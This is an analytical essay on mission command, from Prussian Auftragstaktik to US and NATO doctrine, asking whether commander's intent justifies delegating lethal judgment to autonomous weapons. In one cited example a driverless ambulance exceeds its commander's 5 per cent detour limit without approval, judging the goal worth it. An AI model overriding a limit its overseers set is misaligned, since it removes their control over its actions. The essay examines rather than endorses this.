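# Mission command and commander's intent as a precedent for delegating lethal judgment to machines

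## What mission command is and why it is compared with autonomous weapons

Under mission command, superiors set the purpose and the intended result, and subordinates choose the method. It grew out of Auftragstaktik, a practice of the Prussian and later the German army. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand among the countries whose forces say they follow it. NATO has also adopted it as its command philosophy. The paper, written mostly by researchers at Australian universities, proposes that commanders direct autonomous machines in this way too. That proposal becomes contentious when the machines are armed.

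A company commander sends a platoon, about thirty soldiers under a lieutenant, to hold a bridge so that a supply column can cross the river before dark. Enemy patrols are in the area. Early in the afternoon, the column diverts to a ford five kilometres upstream because shelling has wrecked the road beyond the bridge. The lieutenant learns this from a dispatch rider. She tries to radio the company commander but can't get through.

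Suppose first that she was ordered to occupy two particular houses, place the machine gun at a specified spot, and stay until eight in the evening. This is detailed command. She follows the order while she keeps trying the radio, perhaps sends a runner, and waits for someone with the authority to change it. She may well suspect that nobody needs the bridge she is guarding, but the order didn't include the reason for the task, so she can't tell when it no longer serves its purpose.

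Suppose instead that the company commander told her to hold the bridge so that the column could cross before dark. The bridge mattered because of the column, and the column is now going somewhere else. Under mission command, the lieutenant has to ask what her commander would want if he knew what she knows. He would probably want the ford covered. If she cannot reach him, she moves to the ford or sends part of the platoon, and reports as soon as the radio works.

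The likely answer may still be wrong. The battalion, one level further up, might need the same bridge for an attack the next morning, in which case leaving it empty would help the enemy. If she moves to the ford, her soldiers will also have to judge whom to shoot in a place and among people that neither the original order nor their briefing covered.

The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) tells subordinates who have time to report a change in the situation and recommend a course of action before they act. Those who cannot reach the commander, or who would lose a fleeting chance by waiting, "must depart from their orders". They should first consider whether the gain outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation, and whether the action serves the higher commander's purpose. If still in doubt, they should act, so long as the action stays within what the commander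 wants to achieve. A subordinate who stayed put out of obedience alone could therefore be at fault. The Army's 1941 field regulations already warned that inaction would bring more severe censure than an error of judgment.

### The vocabulary of command

Command and control are separate things, though soldiers usually say the words together. Command is the lawful authority that a commander holds over subordinates through rank or assignment, along with responsibility for what they do. The U.S. Army insists that it belongs to an individual, never to a headquarters. Control means regulating forces so that their actions serve the commander's intent, which involves gathering reports, following progress, and synchronising and correcting units. At the bridge, the company commander keeps command of the platoon all afternoon but loses most of his control when the radio fails. Australian doctrine, as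 Hepworth and colleagues quote it, similarly assigns responsibility, authority and accountability to command, and a narrower authority over execution to control.

Mission command is one approach to command and control, although the US Army blurred the two between 2012 and 2019. It is based on a view of war as chaotic. No single person knows enough to make every important decision in a battle, or could keep up with the number of them, and the people nearest to events often see them better. Commanders who follow this approach therefore prefer to let those people decide.

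Detailed command is the opposite approach, in which orders also prescribe how subordinates do the task. The U.S. Army still counts air assaults, obstacle breaches and river crossings among the operations that may need tight central control, because many units must act together in a short time. A pursuit leaves subordinates far more room to decide for themselves. One operation can involve both approaches. An air assault, for example, needs a precise timetable for the flight and landing but a much looser plan for the ground fighting that follows. Most command falls somewhere between the two, and how much a commander delegates depends on, among other things, the subordinates' training, mutual trust, the legal and ethical ambiguity of the situation, and what armies call shared understanding, which is how far everyone has the same picture of the situation, the purpose and the risks.

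A mission order states the result to achieve but not the steps to it. It is a way of writing orders, not a separate class of document. The lieutenant's second order became a mission order when the company commander replaced the houses and the machine gun with the column. Ulysses Grant wrote one on a much larger scale in April 1864, during the American Civil War. He told William Sherman to break up the opposing Confederate army, push as far as he could into the enemy's interior and damage its resources, but expressly declined to draw up the plan of campaign. He asked to see Sherman's plan, and Sherman sent one within the week.

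Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, often with its method or key tasks. Subordinates use it to decide what to do when the plan no longer fits the situation.

Disciplined initiative means acting without new orders, or beyond existing ones, while staying within the commander's intent. A disciplined subordinate follows the plan for as long as it suits the situation, so the lieutenant would be wrong to leave the bridge merely because she had thought of something better to do. Once the plan no longer makes sense, the Army's doctrine requires subordinates to take the initiative.

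### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most writers start from the American definition in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). The first edition, from 2012, used the phrase "a human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the word "human" had been removed. Both editions define an autonomous weapon by what the operator still has to do after activating it.

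A technically simple weapon can therefore be autonomous. The US Congressional Research Service notes that the directive classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, not by technical sophistication. The definition also explicitly covers weapons that a person supervises and can override, provided they can choose and attack targets without that person's help. Other countries have adopted similar definitions that differ in detail, but governments have not agreed on a common one in international talks. The American definition remained the point of reference in July 2026, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating it rather than starting again.

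The definition covers a wide variety of weapons. A gun beside the bridge that shoots down incoming rockets while an operator watches the screen, ready to stop it, is an autonomous weapon. So is a drone that circles over the far bank for an hour with no link to an operator, searching for anything that matches its stored picture of an armoured vehicle, and dives on what it finds. The two differ in how long they run, over what area, against what sort of target, and in whether anyone can call them off. A machine that could drive itself to the bridge across broken ground would still fall outside the definition if it fired only at targets an operator had picked.

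Autonomy is thus a matter of degree, and a machine can have much of it in one function and little in another. Hepworth and colleagues describe it as a spectrum that covers how a machine moves and how it senses, identifies and engages targets. They also think it would be hard to name a fully autonomous weapon in successful use today. That depends on how strictly "fully" is defined, since the supervised gun at the bridge already meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

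### From the lieutenant to the machine

A person who steers a weapon from a distance needs a working link to it. An enemy has good reason to attack that link, and once jamming has cut it, the weapon either stops being useful or continues alone. Armies also want automation partly so they can sense, decide and act faster than their opponents, and they lose much of that advantage if a person must approve each step. Hepworth and colleagues argue from both points that close supervision fails where autonomous systems would be most valuable. Supervision also becomes harder as the number of machines grows. In The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, the defence technology columnist Joey Gagnard looks forward to one person directing many machines, where each aircraft now has its own pilot. No one can watch a whole swarm as closely as a pilot watches a single aircraft.

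In all these circumstances the commander must decide beforehand what may happen unsupervised, and within what limits. Armies have faced this problem before, because for most of their history orders travelled slowly. The US Army's Field Service Regulations of 1905 stated that "detailed instructions are to be avoided" when an order would take so long to arrive that the situation might change on the way. The writer was to stress the objective and leave the means open. A commander with a jammed data link faces much the same problem as one in 1905 with a slow courier, so it is natural to ask whether the same remedy would work.

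The question has some practical urgency. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, ordered his department to prepare for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command is still only a proposal. The next day the Army issued guidance that calls for, among many other things, faster fielding of autonomous "fires" (artillery, rockets and similar weapons) by the 2028 fiscal year.

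Gagnard answers that a commander can delegate control to a machine while keeping command. The mildest of his sample orders is to carry out surveillance of a defined area and find the enemy. The most severe, for use in a major war and where no civilians are present, is to "identify and destroy targets" in a defined area. This second order resembles a mission order because it specifies a result but not the steps. Unlike the order about the column, it does not include the commander's reason for wanting that result.

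Hepworth and colleagues put more weight on purpose. In their scheme, the commander passes authority through a statement of intent to "a subordinate (human or machine)", which then acts with disciplined initiative. Their fictional example involves a driverless vehicle, not a weapon, taking a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells the vehicle to request approval for any detour that would lengthen the journey by more than 5 per cent. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent and the request fails to get through, but the vehicle takes the detour anyway because the overriding purpose is to save the soldier's life. The commander approves the decision afterwards. The example broadly resembles that of the lieutenant at the bridge, with software making the decision instead of her.

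Neither Gagnard nor Hepworth and colleagues set out in full the reasoning that would carry such a scheme over to weapons. It can be put in three premises, which together make up the argument from precedent:

1. Armies rightly delegate lethal decisions to subordinates who act on their commander's intent.
2. A machine can stand in the same relation to a commander's intent as those subordinates do.
3. That relation is what makes the delegation right, so delegating to the machine is justified in the same way.

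The first premise concerns only people. Commanders decide how much to delegate by judging each subordinate's ability and experience, and they keep some decisions for themselves. Someone could accept that the lieutenant may take her platoon to the ford on her own authority but doubt that she may also decide for herself what kinds of people or objects her soldiers may attack there. If armies hand down less lethal discretion than the word "delegate" suggests, the precedent is narrower even before it is applied to machines.

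The second premise can be read in two ways. On the modest reading, the machine only has to stay inside limits that the commander set with the purpose in mind, such as a stretch of river, certain hours and a type of vehicle. On the demanding reading, it has to reinterpret intent as the lieutenant did, by working out what the commander would want now that the facts behind the order have changed. An automatic gun set to guard the bridge until eight would meet only the modest reading, since it would stay within its limits all evening but keep guarding the bridge long after the column had gone to the ford. The driverless ambulance in the story would have to meet the demanding reading, at least for the few minutes when it has no contact with its commander.

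The third premise would remain open even if a machine passed the harder test, because acting well on intent may be only part of what justifies the trust armies place in a lieutenant. The U.S. Army describes disciplined initiative as a duty and ties delegation to confidence that soldiers build through shared hardship and personal example. If the justification rests partly on that duty and confidence, a machine that drove to the ford at the right moment would still lack something the lieutenant has. A defender of the argument can reply that the people at the ford have more at stake in whether force goes where the commander lawfully intended than in the inner life of whoever or whatever applies it. Gagnard adds in The Cipher Brief that all responsibility for the mission stays with the commander. Under Army doctrine, a commander likewise keeps his own responsibility when he delegates to human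 subordinates, who remain accountable to him.

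## Auftragstaktik in the Prussian and German army, 1858 to 1945

The argument from precedent has as its first premise that armies rightly delegate lethal decisions, and this premise draws much of its appeal from the German army. Sigg (2011), in *Auftragstaktik*, noted that some writers had called the method the "secret of victory" behind German performance in the wars of unification and both world wars. The word *Auftragstaktik* joins *Auftrag*, a task together with its purpose, to *Taktik*, though it describes a way of leading more than a tactic, and it applied to field armies as well as platoons. Military writers began to use it in the 1890s, alongside rival terms such as *Auftragsverfahren* ("task system"). By then the army had been arguing about the method itself for about thirty years.

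### The order of 1858 and the breech-loading rifle

In 1858 Prince William became regent of Prussia for his ailing brother, King Frederick William IV, and put a fairly junior general, Albrecht von Roon, in charge of reorganising the army. On 16 December William issued a Cabinet Order against superiors who intervened too early in their subordinates' work. He wrote that such interference took the joy out of service and stopped officers from learning to act for themselves. It also harmed the superiors, because a general who kept doing his old job never grew into the new one. He made it his generals' duty to oppose this "evil" vigorously. The order later became known as the "Magna Charta of Independence", and the historian David Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, calls it radical for its time.

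Prince Friedrich Karl, a former pupil of Roon's, commanded III Corps and took up the order with enthusiasm. In an essay on the spirit of the Prussian officer, he claimed that no other army had officers so independent of their superiors. He also told a story about a staff officer who calmly carried out an order. A senior general told the man that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would "know when to disobey". Friedrich Karl did not give the circumstances or say what the officer should have refused to do. Stahel finds it remarkable that anyone in a nineteenth-century army, especially the Prussian one, would repeat the story so casually. He adds that training, tradition and an insular culture had already determined much of these officers' thinking, so they were hardly free spirits. This probably made it easier to give them freedom, since a general could guess fairly well how they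 would use it.

New weapons gave the order practical importance. Breech-loading rifles, which are loaded from the rear of the barrel, let soldiers fire faster and reload lying down. Troops in dense columns suffered terribly from such fire, so officers spread their men out. Sonnenberger (2015), in *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik*, estimates that a company with one platoon out in front as skirmishers covered about 150 paces in width and as many in depth, a large area for one captain to control by voice in battle. Armies had also grown so large that they had to march in separate bodies to avoid overloading the roads and to find food, often far from their commanding general.

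### Moltke's instructions and the wars of unification

Helmuth von Moltke headed the Prussian General Staff from 1857 to 1888 and is conventionally considered the founder of mission command. Rosseels (2012), in *Moltke’s Mission Command Philosophy in the Twenty-First Century*, credits him as the first military leader to recognise that a single central commander could no longer direct an army's formations. Moltke disliked long orders. According to the historian Jörg Muth, in The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach*, the quantity of paper at the staff's 1858 war games appalled him. He ruled that an order should contain only what the subordinate could not determine for himself to reach his goal.

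Moltke's *Instructions for Large Unit Commanders* followed in 1869. Junior staff officers drafted them, and he rewrote parts of them. Commanders were to order no more than was absolutely necessary and to avoid planning beyond what they could foresee, because situations in war change fast and detailed orders that reach far ahead seldom succeed completely. The higher the authority, "the shorter and more general" its orders should be. Each level below would add the detail it needed, down to the spoken order on the spot.

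Moltke thought it absurd for an officer to wait for an order that could not arrive. But he believed that an officer usually served the army as a whole best by carrying out his superior's will.

The three wars of German unification, against Denmark in 1864, Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, tested these ideas. Friedrich Karl himself provided an early example. On 2 February 1864 his task was to secure a narrow neck of land on the way to the Danish defences. He reached it by nine in the morning and, hoping to surprise the Danes before they withdrew, went on to attack the fortified crossing at Missunde. The attack failed with nearly 200 casualties, and the Prussians crossed the river elsewhere four days later. Even before the war, Moltke had thought a crossing at Missunde would be very difficult. The General Staff nevertheless cited the decision in a published case study as proof of an "enterprising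 spirit". Sonnenberger concludes from this that the Staff valued independent decisions in themselves, regardless of the results.

At Königgrätz, the decisive battle against Austria, General Albert von Bonin had written permission to advance before orders arrived from his direct superior, but he waited for them and lost hours. General Constantin von Alvensleben, who led troops of the Guard, marched towards the sound of the guns without orders and relieved Prussian units that were close to defeat around noon. The king awarded him Prussia's highest decoration for bravery.

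The war with France began with a less successful example of a commander acting on his own initiative. In August 1870 General Karl von Steinmetz, commanding the First Army, had orders to concentrate on the right of the Second Army so that the two could fight together and his army could strike the French flank. Instead, he advanced directly on the French at Spicheren. His troops blocked roads that Moltke had reserved for the Second Army and cut its advance guard off from its main body, and Moltke's plan to encircle the French near the border collapsed. The Prussians won at Spicheren but suffered two casualties for every French casualty, whereas at Königgrätz they had inflicted four for each of their own.

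Moltke reacted by tightening control. For the next stage of the campaign, only the royal headquarters could assign or change the armies' roads and directions. He relaxed control again once the French were retreating. The staff's official study did not judge Steinmetz and justified the direct orders by the need to coordinate several armies.

Practice varied just as much at lower levels of command. Stahel cites cases in which higher commanders suppressed their subordinates' initiative, and others in which subordinates needed prodding to show any. On the eve of the battle of Gravelotte in August 1870, General August von Goeben complained that officers were often told not to take a step without an order, while he kept telling his own generals to act independently.

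### The normal tacticians and the regulations of 1888 and 1906

After the victory over France, German officers still disagreed about how tightly to control troops in combat. Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski spoke for the "normal tacticians", who wanted the army to prescribe binding standard forms of combat. According to *The Auftragstaktik Problem*, a book extract on the German army before and during 1914, both sides argued from the same experience of troops scattering under fire. Scherff and Boguslawski held that modern fire was already breaking units apart and that detailed orders would counteract this. Sigismund von Schlichting, their leading opponent, replied that company officers could no longer tightly control such thin firing lines, so the army should give each small unit a clear task and leave it room to act.

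One of the normal tacticians wrote that even excellent generals and ideally trained sub-commanders would achieve little with troops who had not practised fixed formations and regulated fire. Stahel sees more than conservatism in this view. An infantry attack of the period required many units to combine their numbers and fire, and nobody had shown how they would do so if each leader chose his own method. Two advocates of independence, Schlichting and his fellow general Wilhelm von Blume, warned against making it an absolute law and accepted that some situations required a commander to restrict his subordinates.

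In its infantry regulations of 1888, the army sided with Schlichting. A battalion commander was now to conduct a battle by giving missions to his companies. He could bypass a company commander only when an obvious misunderstanding or mistake threatened to take the fight in a direction he had not intended. In the foreword, Emperor William II threatened to force officers into retirement if they narrowed this leeway. He wanted superiors to punish breaches of the drill and parade rules, but to correct mistaken readings of the combat rules through instruction. The supporters of Auftragstaktik won the theoretical debate only after the army had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, and the regulations of 1906 confirmed the outcome.

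Those regulations give the clearest account of what a subordinate was entitled to do, and in Sonnenberger's translation it is an obligation as much as a right. If the person who gave an order was in no position to direct its execution properly, or if events had made the order obsolete, the subordinate had a duty to disobey or alter it and to report what he had done. He remained fully responsible for the departure. The lieutenant at the bridge could have moved to the ford under this rule, but she would have answered for it if the battalion turned out to need the bridge.

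The same text condemned officers who made arbitrary decisions without regard to the wider operation, or who acted like know-it-alls instead of obeying. It also told leaders that omission and neglect were more serious faults than a mistaken choice of means. An officer could choose his methods and, in an emergency, even drop the task itself, but he always had to serve his superior's purpose.

An officer's freedom to use his own judgment varied with his rank. The more troops he could move on his own authority, the more of the operation he had to understand before acting. The 1910 edition of Moltke's *Instructions* told commanders of smaller units to follow the old rule of marching to the sound of the guns, but higher commanders first had to consider how their decision would affect the overall aim of the campaign.

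### How old was the tradition?

Robert Citino, a well-known historian of the German army, presents Auftragstaktik as an unbroken tradition from the seventeenth century to the end of the Second World War. Muth similarly writes in The Strategy Bridge that the practice began in the seventeenth century, that Frederick the Great ordered it on the battlefield a hundred years later, and that Moltke first described it as a system.

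Stephan Leistenschneider reached a different conclusion in the early 2000s, in what Stahel calls the first truly scholarly treatment of the subject. He found that Auftragstaktik was controversial from the start and did not grow naturally out of Prussian military tradition. The reforms that Gerhard von Scharnhorst led after Napoleon crushed the Prussian army in 1806 gave later thinkers a starting point, but Auftragstaktik did not follow directly from them. A long "paper war" followed and remained unresolved into the twentieth century.

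The army's manuals fit this account better. Sonnenberger shows that the drill regulations of 1812 already asked skirmishers to use their own judgment, but the 1847 edition added nothing new and dealt largely with mechanical forms. Real change came only in 1876, after the war with France. Muth himself writes that Moltke and his pupils needed thirty years to get the idea adopted, which would be odd if Prussian officers had followed it for two centuries.

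Citino may have a looser kind of continuity in mind. In *How the Germans Defined Auftragstaktik*, Vandergriff (2018) reports him as saying that the Germans hardly used that term and spoke instead of *Selbständigkeit*, the independence of a subordinate. Prussia certainly had headstrong generals long before 1858, but a habit among some commanders differs from a rule that an institution writes down, teaches and expects of every officer. Leistenschneider has the better evidence on the rule. It was still young in 1914, and many officers had opposed it.

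### Practice in the First World War

General Hermann von François opened the war in the east much as Steinmetz had opened the war of 1870. He had orders to help defend Königsberg but attacked the Russians at the border without telling his army headquarters, which learned of the battle when his artillery asked for more ammunition. He won and faced no consequences.

In the west the army commanders also had great freedom, partly because headquarters could not reach them. The supreme command had a single transmitter for all seven armies, according to *The Auftragstaktik Problem*, and messages often arrived up to 24 hours late. The chief of staff was the elder Moltke's nephew and namesake. On 1 and 2 September 1914, as the campaign neared its crisis, his headquarters received no reports from the First or Second Army, the two most important formations on the right wing.

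Jonathan Boff, a historian of the Western Front, describes this period as chaos in Task & Purpose's *Don’t Believe All Those Stories About The Germans And Mission Command*. Headquarters alternated between trying to control everything and leaving subordinates to manage on their own. Moltke's successor, Erich von Falkenhayn, knew that other generals wanted him gone, and he kept control by rationing resources and placing trusted men outside the normal chain of command. Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff took over in August 1916 and did delegate. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria recalled having a free hand throughout the Battle of the Somme. But within a few months, as the pressure mounted, Ludendorff drew authority back to the centre, and eventually he told front-line divisions where to put individual anti-tank batteries.

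Boff therefore calls German mission command in that war a fiction at divisional level and above, though he allows that it may have worked for platoon and company commanders. He also thinks the pretence itself did damage, because subordinates never knew quite where their authority ended. His argument is short and covers only senior headquarters on one front, and Stahel considers the role of Auftragstaktik in the war as a whole under-researched. Still, a recent study that Stahel cites also finds that trench warfare weakened the practice in the west from 1917.

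### Radio and the Second World War

Between the wars, German officers reopened the dispute in their professional journals, mainly because of radio. Some argued that it reduced the friction between levels of command and with it the need for independence. They questioned whether the problem that initiative was supposed to solve was still as large, without denying that initiative was a virtue. Hepworth and colleagues make the reverse argument that commanders must delegate to machines when links are jammed. In both arguments, the case for delegation depends partly on how well a commander can reach his subordinate, and it is weaker when communications are good.

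Sigg's 2014 book partly supports the officers who made the argument about radio. He traced Auftragstaktik in theory and practice from 1869 to 1945, with detailed case studies of three divisions on the Eastern Front (the 385th Infantry Division, the 10th Motorised Infantry Division and the elite *Grossdeutschland*). He found that independent action without prior consultation was the exception at the lower levels. Better communications and the German custom of leading from the front allowed senior officers to direct their subordinates very closely, so subordinates had little room to act alone and often little need. In a 1944 document, the head of training for a reserve army put the proportions at "Deviation from the order 5%, adherence to it 95%". These round figures look like a rule of thumb and may partly reflect the balance he wanted.

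The Swedish war studies professor Ångström (2025), in *Det alla officerare borde känna till om uppdragstaktik*, a review of Sigg's book, concludes that Auftragstaktik was an emergency solution. The Germans normally commanded through plans and hierarchy. A subordinate acted alone when a fleeting opportunity appeared and he either could not reach his superior or had good reason, from contingency planning or exercises, to believe he was following his superior's intent. However, three divisions are a small sample, and Stahel notes that they were mostly on the defensive in 1942 and 1943. A fast advance like the one through Sedan in 1940 may have left junior leaders more to decide.

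Admirers of Auftragstaktik can point to cases like one in Muth, who cites an American intelligence report about a German position that held out for three days against a whole regiment with heavy artillery and air support. The defenders were the remnants of three broken units under a lieutenant of 22, who had taken command two days before because all his superiors were dead. The report is good evidence that the army trained its junior officers to take over in a crisis, but it provides little evidence of how much freedom the lieutenant had while those superiors were alive. His situation also fits Ångström's description of an emergency rather well.

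Senior generals behaved differently. Sigg found that at the operational level, where commanders direct divisions, corps and armies, they insisted on their freedom to act even when this meant contradicting the intent of their orders. He blamed ambition, rivalry, resentment of higher authority and constant exaggeration of what an attack could achieve, and wondered whether a "cavalry" or "tank mentality" lay behind it. Stahel, who has studied several leading panzer generals, broadly agrees but finds aggressive habits across the whole army, in varying degrees. Some generals justified operations they had chosen themselves by claiming to follow orders "to destroy the enemy", a purpose so broad that almost any attack would serve it. The normal tacticians had feared that something like this would happen.

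Together, these findings contradict the popular picture of a sergeant or lieutenant doing what his commander would have wanted. The records more often show generals pursuing their own aims. Individual cases are also difficult to judge, because acting in the spirit of an order is hard to distinguish from exceeding it. Sonnenberger observes that historical examples often seem to leave success as the only test. Ångström rejects that test because counting only successful decisions as Auftragstaktik assumes from the outset that the method works. He praises Sigg for also considering its drawbacks, such as needless losses or the delay of a larger attack.

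Decentralised responsibility exposed officers to greater danger, although Stahel cautions that nobody can separate this effect from the army's general appetite for risk and its emphasis on command from the front. Five weeks into the invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the 20th Panzer Division reported that its infantry brigades had lost half their officers. A command method that relies on years of training and a shared outlook is hard to sustain with such losses, and the army's leadership suffered in a long war.

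Stahel concludes that there was never a golden age of Auftragstaktik. How far commanders practised it depended on the situation, the level of command, the communications available and the personalities involved. Sigg doubts that any one definition could apply to all combat operations.

### What the doctrine was for

According to Stahel, the German army before 1945 designed Auftragstaktik only to make its commanders more effective in battle. Today's German army, the Bundeswehr, and the Australian Army also justify their leadership principles on ethical, legal, political and social grounds, and demand that people account for their actions. Sigg even argues that Auftragstaktik suits the Bundeswehr primarily because it matches the ideal of the soldier as a "citizen in uniform". He warns against interpreting the older principle in terms of the modern one.

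This leaves a gap in the first premise of the argument from precedent. German experience offers rather mixed evidence that delegation can help an army win, but showing that armies *rightly* delegate lethal decisions requires the legal and ethical grounds that modern forces have since claimed. The duty to disobey illustrates the difference. German soldiers today must by law refuse an order if carrying it out would be a crime, a duty that Sonnenberger treats as quite separate from initiative. Under the 1906 regulations, the duty arose when an order no longer suited the battle, and an officer could fully meet it by finding a better way to win.

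## How the United States and NATO adopted mission command

In the 1970s, armies that had fought Germany thirty years earlier began to study its command methods as a model. NATO expected a war in central Europe to begin with an attack by much larger Soviet forces, and American officers wanted to know how a smaller army could hold them off. Earlier American admirers of the Prussians had mostly looked to Moltke, but Generals William DePuy and Donn Starry looked to the German forces that had fought outnumbered on the Eastern Front, according to War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025).

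Delegation offered NATO a way to make up for its smaller numbers by acting faster. Soviet units would arrive in successive waves and try to jam NATO's radios. A battalion commander who saw a chance to counterattack between waves could easily lose it while asking for permission.

The Eastern Front was a slightly awkward model, though, because Sigg later found that junior leaders there had little independence. The Americans may have drawn on the German army's reputation as much as on its everyday practice.

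DePuy oversaw the 1976 edition of FM 100-5, the US Army's main manual on operations. It concentrated on defence against a larger attacker and had little to do with subordinates' independence. The 1982 edition, which Starry shaped, made initiative one of its main principles and called for commanders to use mission orders. The Marine Corps followed in 1989, when its commandant, General Alfred Gray, issued a short book, *Warfighting*, to the whole corps. In Britain, General Nigel Bagnall promoted similar ideas during the 1980s, first as a commander in West Germany and then as head of the army, which published *British Military Doctrine* in 1989.

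Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, credit the Marines with pioneering formal thinking about mission command in the American forces. But in a 1996 publication on command and control, the Marines wrote that no commander would rely entirely on either detailed or mission methods, and that the right mixture depended on the task, the enemy and, "perhaps most of all, the qualities of our people".

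The term "mission command" entered US Army doctrine only in the early 2000s, when *FM 6-0* made it the Army's concept of command and control.

### The six principles of 2012 and the seven of 2019

In May 2012 the U.S. Army replaced that manual and set out six principles. Commanders and their subordinates were to build teams whose members trust one another, make sure everyone has the same picture of the situation, state the commander's intent clearly, give mission orders, act with disciplined initiative and accept sensible risks. The Army also broadened the term "mission command" to mean a philosophy, a group of headquarters tasks that the Army calls a warfighting function, and the computer systems that supported them.

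The Army later decided that this had caused "unforeseen ambiguity", as Stenson and Crisco (2019) report in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*. The 2019 manual brought back "command and control" as the general term, and the Army renamed the warfighting function and the computer systems to match. Mission command became the Army's approach to command and control, one that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". The definition's last four words make delegation conditional.

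The principles became seven, and competence now came first:

| Principle in 2019 | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Competence | Commanders, subordinates and teams learn their jobs through training, education and experience, and commanders keep checking that they have. |
| Mutual trust | Commanders rely on their subordinates' judgment, and subordinates can expect support for the decisions they make. |
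| Shared understanding | Every level keeps exchanging information and views, because a common picture of the situation soon goes out of date. |
| Commander's intent | The commander personally writes a statement of purpose and end state, short enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. |
| Mission orders | Orders give the result and the reason for it, and prescribe only as much as coordination requires. |
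| Disciplined initiative | Subordinates follow the plan while it suits the situation, and act within the intent when it no longer does. |
| Risk acceptance | Commanders weigh the danger against the benefit, reduce it where they can, and then act without waiting for certainty. |

Six of the seven principles have a clear counterpart in the older list. Competence is new, and the U.S. Army connects the others to it by saying that how competent a commander judges his subordinates to be determines how far he trusts them to carry out mission orders on their own.

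The American manuals also contain some of the legal and ethical content that the old German regulations lacked. In 2012 the Army said a commander may deviate from an order that is unlawful, needlessly risks soldiers' lives, or no longer fits the situation. Only the last of these grounds resembles the German duty of 1906. The 2019 edition adds that subordinates' decisions should have an ethical basis, and that the higher commander should identify and reduce ethical risk as far as possible instead of leaving it to the subordinate. The Army treats law and ethics as limits on a subordinate's freedom, but still justifies that freedom mainly on the practical grounds of chaos, speed and local knowledge.

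### NATO's version and the editions in force

NATO uses the term in much the same sense as the Americans. For years mission command was one important part of the alliance's command philosophy. Sjøgren and Nilsson (2025) report in *Multinational Mission Command* that NATO made it the overarching philosophy in the 2022 update of its senior doctrine publication, AJP-01. They interviewed 33 senior NATO leaders about how it worked in practice and conclude that NATO commanders lack some of the means a national army uses to put the idea into effect. They recommend that commanders use simple language, arrange exercises that let people take sensible risks, and make sure staffs read and discuss the doctrine.

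Much of the difficulty comes from education. Sjøgren (2025) points out in *Entering the war machine* that each member country trains its own officers, so a NATO commander cannot assume that his staff understand the doctrine in the same way. In *Mission Command: An Exploration of its Issues in Multinational Units*, Ochs (2020) finds that such differences affect how junior leaders behave and whether multinational units accomplish their missions. A Dutch lieutenant and a Polish captain could read the same order and disagree about how much freedom it gives the lieutenant.

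Critics often complain that the modern versions centralise more than the German original. Sjøgren provides some support for this from the multinational headquarters he studied, where the work focused on processing, which he describes as "feeding the beast", and left little room for creative thinking. However, these critics somewhat idealise the original, since German commanders in both world wars often controlled their subordinates closely too.

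The NATO text in force is Edition F of *AJP-01, Allied Joint Doctrine*, from December 2022. Below it is AJP-3, which covers the conduct of joint operations. Edition D of AJP-3 replaced Edition C on the British government's website on 4 September 2025, according to the page for the UK Ministry of Defence's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations (AJP-3)* (2017).

The US Army still appears to use its July 2019 manual. In March 2026 the USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team (2026), which works for the Army's headquarters for Europe and Africa, listed that edition in an unofficial draft. On 30 June 2026 the Army closed its Mission Command Center of Excellence after 16 years and moved its staff and duties to the Combined Arms Command, according to the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Command inactivates Mission Command Center of Excellence* (2026). The general in charge promised that mission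 command doctrine would persist.

The US Air Force has adopted its own formula of centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. Its *Air Force doctrine realigns to create a more lethal, resilient force* describes a January 2025 publication on command and control that applies mission command to the service's preparations for war against a major power.

### What the Army preaches and what it practises

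While the Army was preparing the 2019 manual, General Stephen Townsend, who headed its Training and Doctrine Command, admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". For some, he said, practice differed greatly from the doctrine. General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, agreed that "we preach Mission Command" but do not necessarily practise it day to day. He wanted soldiers to use it even for administrative tasks, because an army has to train as it will fight. The U.S. Army reported that other senior leaders blamed years of mandatory training, which had taken away junior leaders' opportunities to lead.

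Soon afterwards, War Room, the Army War College's online journal, published an article that doubted whether a new manual could solve this. The article drew on an analysis of 52 student research papers on mission command, in which one recurring complaint was that bureaucracy at home bases inhibited it. It also blamed a lack of trust and an aversion to risk. The papers came from officers at a single college and the findings concern life in garrison, so they show little about combat. But if Milley was right about training, a captain who needs approval for every minor decision at home will be poorly prepared to make major ones when his radio fails.

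In *Beyond Auftragstaktik*, Lieutenant Colonel Trent Lythgoe (2020), an instructor at the Army's staff college, offers a psychological explanation. Officers selected for the Army War College score lower than the general population on openness to experience, one of the five traits in a standard personality test, and those selected for brigade command score lower still. Other research links low openness to less risk-taking. Lythgoe infers that Army leaders are particularly averse to risk. His explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because neither finding is about how tightly those officers control their units.

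Lythgoe also thinks commanders confuse risk with uncertainty. If a commander knows that a unit going past a certain ridge will probably face a counterattack beyond the reach of help, he can estimate that risk, and it is sensible to order the unit to stop at the ridge. If he doesn't know what lies past the ridge, he may feel the same urge to tighten control. Lythgoe argues that he should usually loosen it instead, because the people who get there first will need to react to whatever they find.

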